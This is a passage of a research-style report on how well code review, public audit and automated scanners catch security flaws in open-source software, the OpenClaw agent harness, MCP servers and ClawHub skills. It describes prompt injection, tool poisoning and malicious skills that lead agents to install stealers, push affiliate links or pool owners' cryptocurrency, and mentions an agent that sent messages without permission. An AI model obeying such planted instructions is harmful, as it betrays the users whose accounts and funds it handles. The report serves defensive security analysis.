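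Even when a reviewer raises a concern, the code's author may not act on it. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examined review comments in OpenSSL and PHP about coding weaknesses that could lead to vulnerabilities. Code authors tried to fix the weakness in 39–41% of cases and only acknowledged it in 30–36%. In 6–9% of cases, the project accepted the change while the discussion was still unresolved.

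### Do more reviewers help?

Several studies have found more vulnerabilities in code that more people worked on or reviewed. Researchers analysed 159,254 code reviews in the Chromium browser project and 667 vulnerabilities that review had missed. They found that files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* summarises earlier work on the Linux kernel, in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability.

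Extra reviewers don't necessarily cause the extra flaws, because projects tend to assign more people to code that is complicated, changes often or handles untrusted data. Such code would have more flaws with any number of reviewers. Suppose a difficult file starts with ten flaws and its five reviewers catch six, while an easy file starts with one flaw and its only reviewer misses it. The difficult file ends up with four times as many flaws, even though its reviewers caught more of them. Adjusting for file size removes only part of this effect, because files of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

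Extra reviewers could also do harm if each relies on the others, as Viega suspected Mailman's users did. The Chromium data cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of the code. In Chromium OS, where Paul and colleagues controlled for several other features of each review, the number of reviewers had no significant effect.

Having any review at all does seem to help. In research with David Wagner on more than 3,000 open-source projects, Thompson (2017) found in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* that projects that reviewed a larger share of their changes tended to have fewer security bugs. This fits the Chromium result, because a first reviewer may add a lot even if a fifth adds little. But it is only a correlation, and careful projects may both review more changes and write safer code.

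In the Chromium browser, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had helped review fixes for earlier vulnerabilities. Together with the experiments on instructions, this suggests that whether reviewers know what to look for may matter more than how many there are.

### How many people report vulnerabilities?

People outside the code review process can still report flaws that it missed. Alexopoulos and colleagues identified 2,193 people and organisations credited with finding 4,756 vulnerabilities in Linux, PHP, Apache httpd and Mozilla's software, mostly since 2000. A minority of reporters submitted most of the reports: 22% submitted 78% for Mozilla, 28% submitted 72% for Linux, 30% submitted 70% for PHP, and 41% submitted 59% for Apache httpd.

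In a given year, roughly half of the people who reported vulnerabilities in Linux or Mozilla's software were first-time reporters. This gives Raymond some support, since a project that relied only on its regular reporters would miss many flaws. However, only 83 of the reporters had found vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects. The developers of a new harness therefore cannot assume that people who are good at finding flaws in Linux will examine it too.

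All four projects are famous, but few people report security flaws in them compared with the number who use them. Apache httpd ran about a third of websites in 2021, yet it had only 249 CVE records. A typical project has far fewer users and probably a handful of reporters at most.

### More code for the same reviewers

AI has made code much quicker to write, and human reviewers have not kept up. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output as accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. It nearly doubled that number in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

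Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which might suggest quality had held up.

This is weak evidence about security, because developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it rather than fix it. The number of later fixes did not rise either, but fixes also depend on someone noticing the problem. Neither measure directly counts undetected vulnerabilities, service failures or code that has become harder to maintain.

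The study also ended just as output peaked. If people found vulnerabilities in this code as slowly as they did in the older open-source projects, they would find only about 11% within six months. The rate of reversals could therefore have looked flat even if the new code contained many more vulnerabilities.

The company's code is private, but there are similar signs in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on changes from automated accounts. Some of this fall may be because the code needed less correction, but it is also consistent with reviewers having less time for each line.

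Using AI to review code does not appear to have removed the problem of volume. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that developers who review with AI avoid the extra load. This does not show that the tools are useless, because the paper's interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers are more likely to adopt them. Dedicated AI bug finders, which search existing code for flaws, may do more to make up for the shortage of human attention.

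### Test patches in Linux

Even accidental flaws are hard to notice. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux's reviewers would catch deliberate ones. Using false names, they sent the kernel's maintainers small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. They said they intended to stop each patch before it entered the kernel, and presented the experiment as evidence that such an attack could work.

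The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, examined the episode in 2021 and concluded that the review process had worked. It counted five patches, four of which maintainers had rejected or ignored. They accepted the other one, which turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

Neither side's conclusion is secure. A maintainer who ignores a patch keeps it out of the kernel but may not have noticed anything wrong with it. Four harmful patches are also too few to show that review is reliable. Even if each had a 30% chance of getting through, there would still be about a 24% chance that none did.

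The episode also produced better evidence about honest mistakes. In April 2021, the kernel developers suspended contributions from the university and rechecked 435 earlier changes by people there, most of them apparently made in good faith. They found 39 (about 9%) that were wrong and still needed fixing, and another 25 that later changes had already fixed. All 64 had passed review. Not every mistake was a security flaw, but an attacker whose patch resembles an honest mistake has a real chance of getting it through review.

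Many kernel developers were angry that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent, and the researchers withdrew their paper. A project could avoid this objection by having its leaders approve a test without telling reviewers which patches to expect. Without more such tests, most evidence about planted flaws will come from attacks that somebody happened to discover.

### The xz backdoor

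The most important of these discoveries, in 2024, was a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of open-source file-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project.

- **October 2021:** Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list.
- **April to June 2022:** Other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that mental health problems had limited his work on it.
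- **Early 2023:** Jia Tan could now add changes directly, and began publishing releases.
- **24 February 2024:** Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March with changes that made it harder to notice.
- **29 March 2024:** Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the database Postgres, made the backdoor public.

The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data. A script in the release package extracted this code when somebody built the program. The crucial part of that script was missing from the public repository, so anyone who read only the repository would not have seen how the attack worked. On some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of xz. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on the machine.

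Freund found the backdoor while measuring the performance of Postgres, not while auditing xz. He was using a test version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, and noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to xz, studied the code and warned Debian and other distributors, who quickly withdrew the affected versions. The backdoor had reached test versions and some frequently updated systems, but not the stable releases that most servers use.

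Supporters of openness point out that Freund had no connection with xz and needed no permission to investigate. He could trace a half-second delay into its code, and within hours other people were examining the backdoor and publishing their findings. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could have complained to the vendor, but might have struggled to prove the cause. The backdoor became public about five weeks after its release, whereas accidental flaws in public code typically last for years.

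Critics reply that the attack took place largely in public and that review did not stop it. The pressure on Collin was visible on a mailing list, and the disguised files were in a public repository. Scrutiny of newcomers would not have helped, because Jia Tan had already been contributing for more than two years. The project was so small that the attacker was one of the few people who might have reviewed the change. Freund said that the discovery depended on many coincidences, and a faster backdoor might not have caught his attention.

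Both sides have a point, because openness made the investigation much easier but did little to start it. In Atwood's terms, Freund was a "usage eyeball" with the skills to become a "development eyeball" when something looked wrong. That combination is rare, and it helps only if a planted flaw has an effect that users can notice. The case also doesn't show how often public scrutiny catches backdoors, since nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. The most demanding part for the attacker was the two years spent earning the right to publish releases, a stage that someone publishing a malicious skill can often skip.

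## What has public scrutiny found in open agent harnesses?

Public scrutiny of OpenClaw, probably the most closely watched open agent harness, has found hundreds of vulnerabilities. The project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The most common type of flaw let someone bypass a permission check, and the same mistake often appeared in several parts of the program.

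### OpenClaw's first months

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised concerns about its trademark, and OpenClaw two days later. According to *ASTELD*, it gained 60,000 stars on GitHub within four days of the second renaming. On 3 March it passed React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to become the site's most-starred software project. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* puts the total at about 388,000 stars by 26 August.

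Steinberger was the only maintainer until late January. When he opened the project to other contributors, it had no security response team. In mid-February he joined OpenAI, and a foundation began to take over the project. By then, people were already giving the program access to their email, calendars and company accounts.

The first advisories appeared two days after OpenClaw's final name change. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories by 15 April and divided them into three waves. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 602 a month later, and the last row of this table uses that count.

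| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

The credits for the first wave suggest that many people were working separately, though Suwansathit and colleagues describe it as a coordinated audit. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort checked who had found the first 73 flaws. AISLE, the security company he co-founded, had found 15 with an AI system. Five other finders had between four and nine credits each, and everyone else shared the remaining 31.

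The number of advisories published since May is less clear. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) reports that GitHub's database of reviewed advisories listed 629 for OpenClaw on 23 September, more than for any other project. But that database includes only advisories that GitHub has checked, while the earlier count of 602 came from the project's own list. The difference of 27 therefore doesn't show how many flaws people found over the summer.

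Counts of CVE records are lower, partly because many early advisories had no CVE number. *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, gives 433 for the project's first five months of disclosures. As daily.dev notes, most companies' security tools look for CVE numbers, so they can miss a flaw that a project has disclosed on GitHub.

### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of OpenClaw they affected.

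| Part | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and controls access to them | 121 | 26% |
| Messaging adapters | Receive instructions through services such as Slack | 119 | 25% |
| Command filter | Decides which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 15% |
| Sandbox | Limits what the agent's tools can reach | 39 | 8% |
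| Plugin and skill loading | Adds other people's extensions | 28 | 6% |
| Model context | Supplies the text that the model reads | 11 | 2% |
| Three other parts | Connect to the computer, the model provider and other agents | 6 | 1% |

Auditors of ordinary software would recognise most of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of the 602 advisories. The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 let the program reach files outside its intended folder, and 30 let an outsider inject commands. The advisories list 12 of the 446 flaws as critical and 134 as high severity.

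These mistakes can do more harm in a harness than in most programs. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the harness can run commands, open files and use stored passwords, and all its parts have the same privileges. A missing check in a minor component can therefore put the whole computer at risk.

### The same mistake in many places

OpenClaw's messaging adapters show how one design problem can produce many advisories. Developers wrote a separate adapter for each of the 15 messaging services OpenClaw supported, and each adapter had its own code for checking whether a sender was on the owner's list of approved people.

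Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined 35 advisories about these adapters from the first weeks. In 13 of them, the adapter recognised people by a detail that users can change, instead of the permanent identifier that the messaging service assigns. The services' documentation explained the difference, but developers made the same mistake for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and several other services.

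In the Telegram adapter, the unsafe behaviour was intentional. The project had an automated test to confirm that it worked. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that the adapter blocked the messages it had previously let through. Anyone who had relied on the tests before the fix would have concluded that the code was correct.

Each fix repaired one adapter and left the others as they were. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. This assumes its author would have written it correctly, but sharing the code would help even without that assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 20% chance of making the mistake. If 15 developers write separate adapters, three will be faulty on average, and the chance that all 15 are sound is about 3.5%. With one shared function,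 the average is still three, because there is a 20% chance that all 15 adapters are faulty. But auditors have only one piece of code to check, one fix repairs every adapter, and any new adapter can use code they have already examined.

The command filter had a similar problem. It relied on a command's wording to predict what the command would do, but the same command can be written in many ways. Maintainers could fix each reported case without removing the underlying weakness.

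Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the later flaws resembled the earlier ones. They wrote search rules based on 229 advisories from before April, then tested them on 217 later ones. Depending on the scanning program, the rules flagged something in the affected files for 67% or 75% of the later flaws, about the same as for the earlier ones. This measure is generous because a warning counts even if it concerns something else in the same file. When they ran the rules on the whole program and checked 50 of the warnings, only six were correct.

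Scattered checks were still a problem in September. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 more vulnerabilities. Some arose because a permission did not carry over from one step of a request to the next. In others, the program checked one thing and then acted on another. These flaws are subtler than the adapter flaws, but they also arose because the program did not apply one rule consistently throughout.

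New records about individual adapters also kept appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) and *CVE-2026-100582* (2026), both from 26 September, describe missing authorisation checks in the adapters for Slack and Microsoft Teams. The flyingpenguin post argues that this kind of flaw returns with every new integration. The dates of the records alone don't prove this, since the flaws could be much older.

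### How long did the flaws go unnoticed?

Nobody appears to have measured how long OpenClaw's flaws lasted. Zhang and colleagues found the changes that fixed 472 of the 602 flaws but did not trace when each flaw entered the code. Other researchers could start from those changes, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did with fixes in older projects.

Steinberger released the project on 24 November 2025, so users cannot have been exposed to any flaw in the first wave for more than 84 days before its advisory, or to any of the first 470 for more than 142. Many exposures must have been shorter, since developers were adding code throughout this period. NixOS lists one flaw, in the handling of WhatsApp groups, that was present from version 2026.3.22 until version 2026.6.6. If the version numbers roughly match the release dates, the flaw lasted about 11 weeks, including the time taken to fix it.

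Because OpenClaw is a young project, these short lifetimes don't show how many flaws remain. Suppose all its flaws were present from the first day and people found them at the average rate for mature projects. They would have found 9% by 15 April, so the 470 advisories would imply a total of about 5,200 flaws. If people had found half of the flaws by then, the total would be 940. The advisories are consistent with either figure.

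### Do hundreds of advisories show that public audit works?

In a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger argues that the project became safer so quickly because it is open. The record partly supports him. Strangers began finding serious flaws within days of the program's sudden success, and maintainers fixed hundreds of them. Vincent Koc told GitHub that he had turned to security because Steinberger was ignoring him. He came second in Fort's tally, with nine credits, and is now the foundation's chief architect.

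The flaws may also be getting less serious. About two-thirds of the credits in Fort's tally were for flaws rated high or critical, compared with two of the 24 flaws that Trail of Bits confirmed. This comparison is only suggestive, because the auditors had different aims and the early ones had good reason to look for dramatic results.

But the same record suggests that much of the code reached users with little or no security review. In mid-February, Fort wrote that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few had audited it. His company sells security analysis, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but many of the flaws support his claim. The adapter fixes mostly removed code or made a default more cautious, which suggests to Suwansathit and colleagues that the developers could have written the correct version from the start.

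Routine checks would have caught some of the flaws, but probably not most. Zhang and colleagues ran two standard code scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL, on the 217 later advisories. Together, the scanners flagged something in the affected files for 68 (31%). Finding the rest would have required a person, or a better tool, to work out what the program should allow.

Both interpretations are therefore right, but for different periods. Publishing the code did little to protect users before the program became popular. Public audit removed many flaws once it was famous, but by then users had already been exposed to them. Some of that work could have happened before users were exposed if the release had been more cautious.

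Lesser-known harnesses may not attract as much public scrutiny as OpenClaw. Steinberger writes that "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy", and a flaw in an obscure harness would bring its finder much less attention.

Attention also brought many bad reports. *State of the Claw*, AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Steinberger, gives an average of about 16.6 reports a day. By 30 April, people had submitted 1,309 reports, of which the project had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It had rejected 95 of the 109 that claimed to describe a critical flaw. The maintainers made these judgements themselves, and some of the rejected reports described things the program does by design, such as letting plugins run code. A critic who disagrees with the design would count more of the reports as valid.

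The pace of advisories has slowed since February, but fewer flaws, fewer people looking or stricter maintainers could each explain that.

### What reading the code cannot show

Advisories describe faults in the program, but users also have problems because of how they set it up and what the model does. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Canada looked for both kinds of problem in OpenClaw's GitHub issue tracker, where anyone can report one, and in 13 public Reddit forums.

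Researchers found 358 GitHub issues with a security label and judged that 180 described a concrete concern. Of these, 43 were still open when the researchers collected them and 137 were closed. Attackers can read an open issue as easily as volunteers who might fix it. Closed issues are not always fixed, because maintainers also close issues when they decide to take no action.

The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162 of these, fewer than one in 150 of all the posts collected. The researchers also checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes, but the models could still have missed a couple of hundred relevant posts among the roughly 24,000 discarded.

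The researchers did not test whether the concerns in either source were real vulnerabilities. They sorted the concerns by type, and access problems were the most common, at 35% of the weaknesses they identified. This agrees with the advisories. But the Reddit posts were more often about people's own installations, and some described things that no advisory would cover. One user said OpenClaw had sent messages from their Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. Another said the agent had got stuck repeating a task overnight and in six hours had used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

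A flaw in the harness, a carelessly chosen setting or a bad decision by the model could have caused either incident, and nobody could tell from the public repository which one did.

Settings alone can leave an agent exposed. CertiK, a security company, identified more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations open to anyone on the internet, many with safeguards turned off or permissions that were too broad. CertiK considers such mistakes, in many cases, at least as great a risk as flaws in the code. An auditor can read the default settings in the code but can't tell from it how many people have changed them. Some defaults remain permissive. TechSpot reports that version 2.0, released in August, added several protections but still left the sandbox off by default.

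The model's behaviour is even harder to audit from the code. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. The command filter may then receive what looks like a normal request from the user's own agent, so every part of the harness can work as its developers intended while the agent does something harmful. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, probably more because of what counts as a flaw in the code than because of how much danger users face. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's developers can work hard on vulnerabilities but can't easily solve the problem of the agent acting on its own, which is also what makes it appealing.

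People have to run an agent to learn how it behaves, and the result depends on the settings they choose. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objected that they had given the agents full control of the computer, with the guardrails disabled and no sandbox, and had presented the results as what an ordinary user would get. His objection limits what the study shows about a default installation, but it is less reassuring about the installations CertiK found, many of which had similar weaknesses.

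### Other harnesses, open and closed

Outsiders also find problems in closed harnesses, though often by different methods. Claude Code is Anthropic's closed harness for programming. When users approve a command and tell it not to ask again, it saves the command, including any password in it. Users who then publish their project can publish the password too. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 exposed passwords and keys in 1,994 public repositories.

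Apiiro found these in files that Claude Code had left behind, without seeing its source. If the source had been open, a careful reader might have noticed earlier that the program saved whole commands. But that reader could not have known how many people would publish the file, and the problem was serious because of that number.

An open harness makes it easier to check how a reported flaw was fixed. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a vulnerability in OpenCode, an open-source programming harness, that let a malicious MCP server run code on some users' computers when they tried to sign in to it. The developers have fixed the flaw, and anyone can read the change, judge whether it is complete and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program. Claude Code's users can test whether a fix seems to work, but to know what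 changed they have to rely on Anthropic or on the rare outsider willing to reverse-engineer the program.

These cases can't show whether open harnesses are safer than closed ones, and neither can advisory counts, because the owners of closed products choose what to publish. The finders were fairly similar, though. AISLE and Apiiro are both security companies with an interest in publicity, and each examined a product popular enough to be worth the effort.

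An audit of one harness can also miss flaws in products that other companies build around it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw combines OpenClaw with other software, including a program that runs models on the user's computer. Waqas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a mistake in NemoClaw's network settings let malicious websites reach that program and plant lasting instructions in the agent. An audit of OpenClaw's code alone would not have found this mistake.

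## Are plugins, skills and tool servers checked before people install them?

Automated scanners now check many plugins before people install them, but few plugins get a careful human review. ClawHub added scanners only after attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026. People often install MCP servers straight from their developers' GitHub pages, where nobody has to approve them. Researchers have scanned large numbers of skills and MCP servers for malware and accidental flaws, but scanners make so many mistakes that the reported figures can be misleading.

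### Accidental flaws in MCP servers

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers for the first large study of their security. They dropped servers with fewer than ten stars to exclude toy projects, then scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a standard code scanner. It flagged vulnerabilities in 42 (7.2%). The most common problem was a password or secret key left in the code.

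They also looked for tool poisoning, which ordinary code scanners do not detect. An MCP server gives the agent a written description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to use the tool. In tool poisoning, somebody writes a description that leads the model to do something harmful, such as sending the user's files to a stranger.

The study's 5.5% figure for tool poisoning comes from a much smaller sample. The specialised scanner needed a working copy of each server, so the researchers picked 83 at random and managed to scan 73. The scanner flagged four as potential cases. With a sample this small, the share it would flag among all 583 servers could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

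The specialised scanner read only the descriptions. It did not report that one server required access to the user's whole disk or that another approved sensitive actions automatically, both of which the researchers noticed while setting up the servers.

Most of these servers are small, with a median of about 925 lines of code and two contributors. A competent person could probably read one in a few hours. But a project with two contributors has only one person who can review each contributor's work, and there are tens of thousands of servers to read.

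Studies from 2026 flagged very different shares of the servers they scanned. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran several code analysers on 222 Python servers and found at least one possible weakness in 191 (86%). *My Credentials, Please* (2026) narrowed a catalogue of 21,097 servers to 4,806 before scanning their code. The scan returned results for 4,292 and flagged 2,818 of those (66%). Because of the earlier selection, this share may not apply to the rest of the catalogue.

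In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted only flaws they could exploit. Their system first traces whether text that a model sends to a tool can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, without a safety check. It then sends an agent requests that try to exploit the flaw, and revises them based on what the server does. In 39,884 repositories, they confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by publication.

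One flaw was in bytebot, an agent with about 11,000 stars. Its tool for saving files put the file's location straight into a command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker who got the agent to use a specially written location could take full control of the isolated environment where the program ran.

| Study | Servers scanned | What it counted | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | Warnings from a general code scanner | 7.2% |
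| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | Possible weaknesses from several analysers | 86.0% |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,292 | Possible vulnerabilities in selected servers | 65.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | Flaws confirmed by a working attack | At most 0.27% |

The lowest figure understates the problem because Sun and colleagues looked for only three types of flaw and counted only those that an agent could be made to trigger. The highest figures probably overstate it because they include possible weaknesses that may be harmless in practice.

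As of February 2026, the public CVE catalogue had only 35 records of flaws in open-source MCP servers, according to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). The 67 from Sun and colleagues are nearly twice as many, so the earlier total probably reflected how little people had looked for such flaws.

### How far can these counts be trusted?

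In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI used AI models to examine more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers. Their results show how quickly a count of flaws can shrink when somebody checks them.

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| An AI model searches the code | 17,558 |
| The same model removes claims it cannot support | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
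| A second AI model checks the sample | 438 |
| People review what is left | 93 |

Only 93 of the 2,287 sampled flags (4.1%) turned out to be exploitable vulnerabilities. Human reviewers rejected more than half of the final 438 flags because the model had ignored the context. For example, it sometimes flagged that an attacker could change a database through a tool that already let users change it. The researchers had also instructed the model not to report missing authentication (a check on who is using the server), but it often did.

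Oliveira and Fiser applied the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories to get a central estimate of about 770, but it is a share of flags, not repositories. Applied to the roughly 15,000 flags they sampled from, it gives about 610 vulnerabilities, in at most 3% of the repositories. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 flags that the second model rejected, and the later stages could not recover flaws that the first search had missed.

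False alarms are common with other scanners too. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different servers and got more than half of them running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct, and results were often inconsistent between scanners.

Accuracy also depends on the type of flaw. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person checked 294 warnings from the study's own scanner and judged 56% of them correct. For flaws with a distinctive pattern, such as failing to specify which version of a package to use, 79% to 93% of warnings were correct. For command injection, only seven of 42 warnings were correct. Results for human reviewers of Chromium OS varied in a similar way.

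In tests by Sun and colleagues, two earlier scanners missed 64% to 73% of the flaws, and 25% to 43% of their alerts were false. A count of flaws from such a scanner could therefore be too high or too low, and a clean result is weak evidence that a server is safe.

### Do stars, activity and badges help users choose?

Few users can check a server's code, so many rely on its popularity or on a directory's verification badge. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* tested these signals on 9,695 servers. The company's earlier scans had flagged 5,832 of them. TrendAI set aside the 3,573 whose only issue was missing authentication, which left 2,259 (23%) with other issues.

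The average number of issues per server hardly varied with stars, commits or verification. Servers with no recorded commits were the one exception, with the highest average. TrendAI thinks these were mostly copies that had inherited their flaws from the original projects.

TrendAI sells products that protect MCP servers, so it has an interest in showing that users can't rely on free signals. The most popular group in the comparison also starts at only 50 stars, so it puts a project with 50 stars together with one that has 80,000. If scrutiny makes a difference only for very popular projects, as OpenClaw's history suggests it might, this grouping could hide the effect.

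The comparison doesn't allow for size either. Suppose a popular server has two flaws in 10,000 lines and an obscure one has two in 1,000. The popular server has a tenth as many flaws per line, but the comparison treats the two as equal. The total may matter more to somebody deciding which to install. But researchers would need to compare servers of similar size and purpose to find out whether attention improves code.

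The averages may also exclude servers with no issues, though the post is unclear about this. If they do, they can't show whether obscure servers are more likely to have a flaw.

False alarms could also hide a real difference between popular and obscure servers. TrendAI calls the issues confirmed, but the human review that Oliveira and Fiser describe covered only 438 flags. Suppose a scanner raises 96 false alarms per 100 servers, regardless of popularity, and there are four real flaws per 100 popular servers and eight per 100 obscure ones. The scanner would report 100 issues per 100 popular servers and 104 per 100 obscure ones, a difference of only 4%, even though real flaws are twice as common in the obscure servers.

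TrendAI's data suggest that popular and verified servers still have flaws, but they don't show that popularity and verification make no difference. Verification is especially hard to judge as a single category because some directories inspect the code, while others only confirm who owns the server or count its visitors.

Some evidence suggests that a server's publisher matters for its security. Hasan and colleagues used SonarQube to scan 61 servers that the protocol's own collection lists as official, and found no vulnerabilities. If official servers were as likely to be flagged as the rest, the chance of this result would be about 1%. SonarQube misses many flaws, so these servers may still have some, but an official listing looks more informative than a few dozen stars.

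### Malware on ClawHub

The first wave of malware reached ClawHub in late January 2026, just as OpenClaw was becoming famous. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports 28 malicious skills dated 27–29 January and a second group of 386 that attackers uploaded between 31 January and 2 February. A single account had published 354 skills.

The attackers disguised the skills as tools for trading cryptocurrency, summarising YouTube videos and similar tasks. In the instructions, they claimed that the user first had to install another program, which stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency. They didn't need to exploit any flaw in OpenClaw, because the user or the agent only had to follow the instructions.

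Outsiders noticed the malicious skills within days. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first one within minutes of starting to look, and many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, a company engineer identified a malicious skill called "clawhub" on 2 February. It was gone from the registry the next day, after 7,743 downloads.

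Koi, another security company, ran the widest early audit, examining all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and a human researcher validated every finding. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to what appeared to be one campaign. Those skills used nearly identical tactics, so anyone who recognised one could search for the others. Two of the remaining six were better hidden, with a backdoor about 180 lines into a working program for searching a betting market. The backdoor ran when somebody used the search, so checking only the installation steps would have missed it.

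Removal was slow and incomplete. When OpenSourceMalware last updated its post, on 3 February, most of the malicious skills it had found were still in ClawHub's public GitHub repository. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* explains that OpenClaw's team removed malicious skills from the registry but left them in this repository. People who copied the whole repository therefore received skills that the project had already judged dangerous.

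Popularity was a poor guide to safety here too. The account behind the 354 skills had almost 7,000 downloads, and some of its skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. One suspected attacker had also starred another's skills. Attackers can add stars with almost no effort, so stars are even weaker evidence that a skill is free of malware than that it is free of accidental flaws.

### The screening that followed

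After these reports, ClawHub began to screen skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs, and with its own system, ClawScan. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describes the resulting process. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static analyser looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to assess the instructions and the permissions they require. ClawScan gives these results and information about the publisher to another language model, which rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

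The early version of this screening missed some serious cases. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download:

- Two skills for users of the financial charting service TradingView told them to run a command from another website, which installed a program that stole data. This was the same trick as in January, but ClawHub had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other.
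- A skill called omnicogg put its harmful command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 MB of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- A skill that posed as a financial adviser fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent always to use links that earned the publisher money.
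- A fifth skill got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new coin, which the skill's operator bought first at the lowest price.

OpenClaw deleted all five malicious skills and banned the accounts behind them after Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported them. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's products, so it also benefits when people worry about skills. At least five malicious skills got past the screening, but we can't tell from that count what share it stopped.

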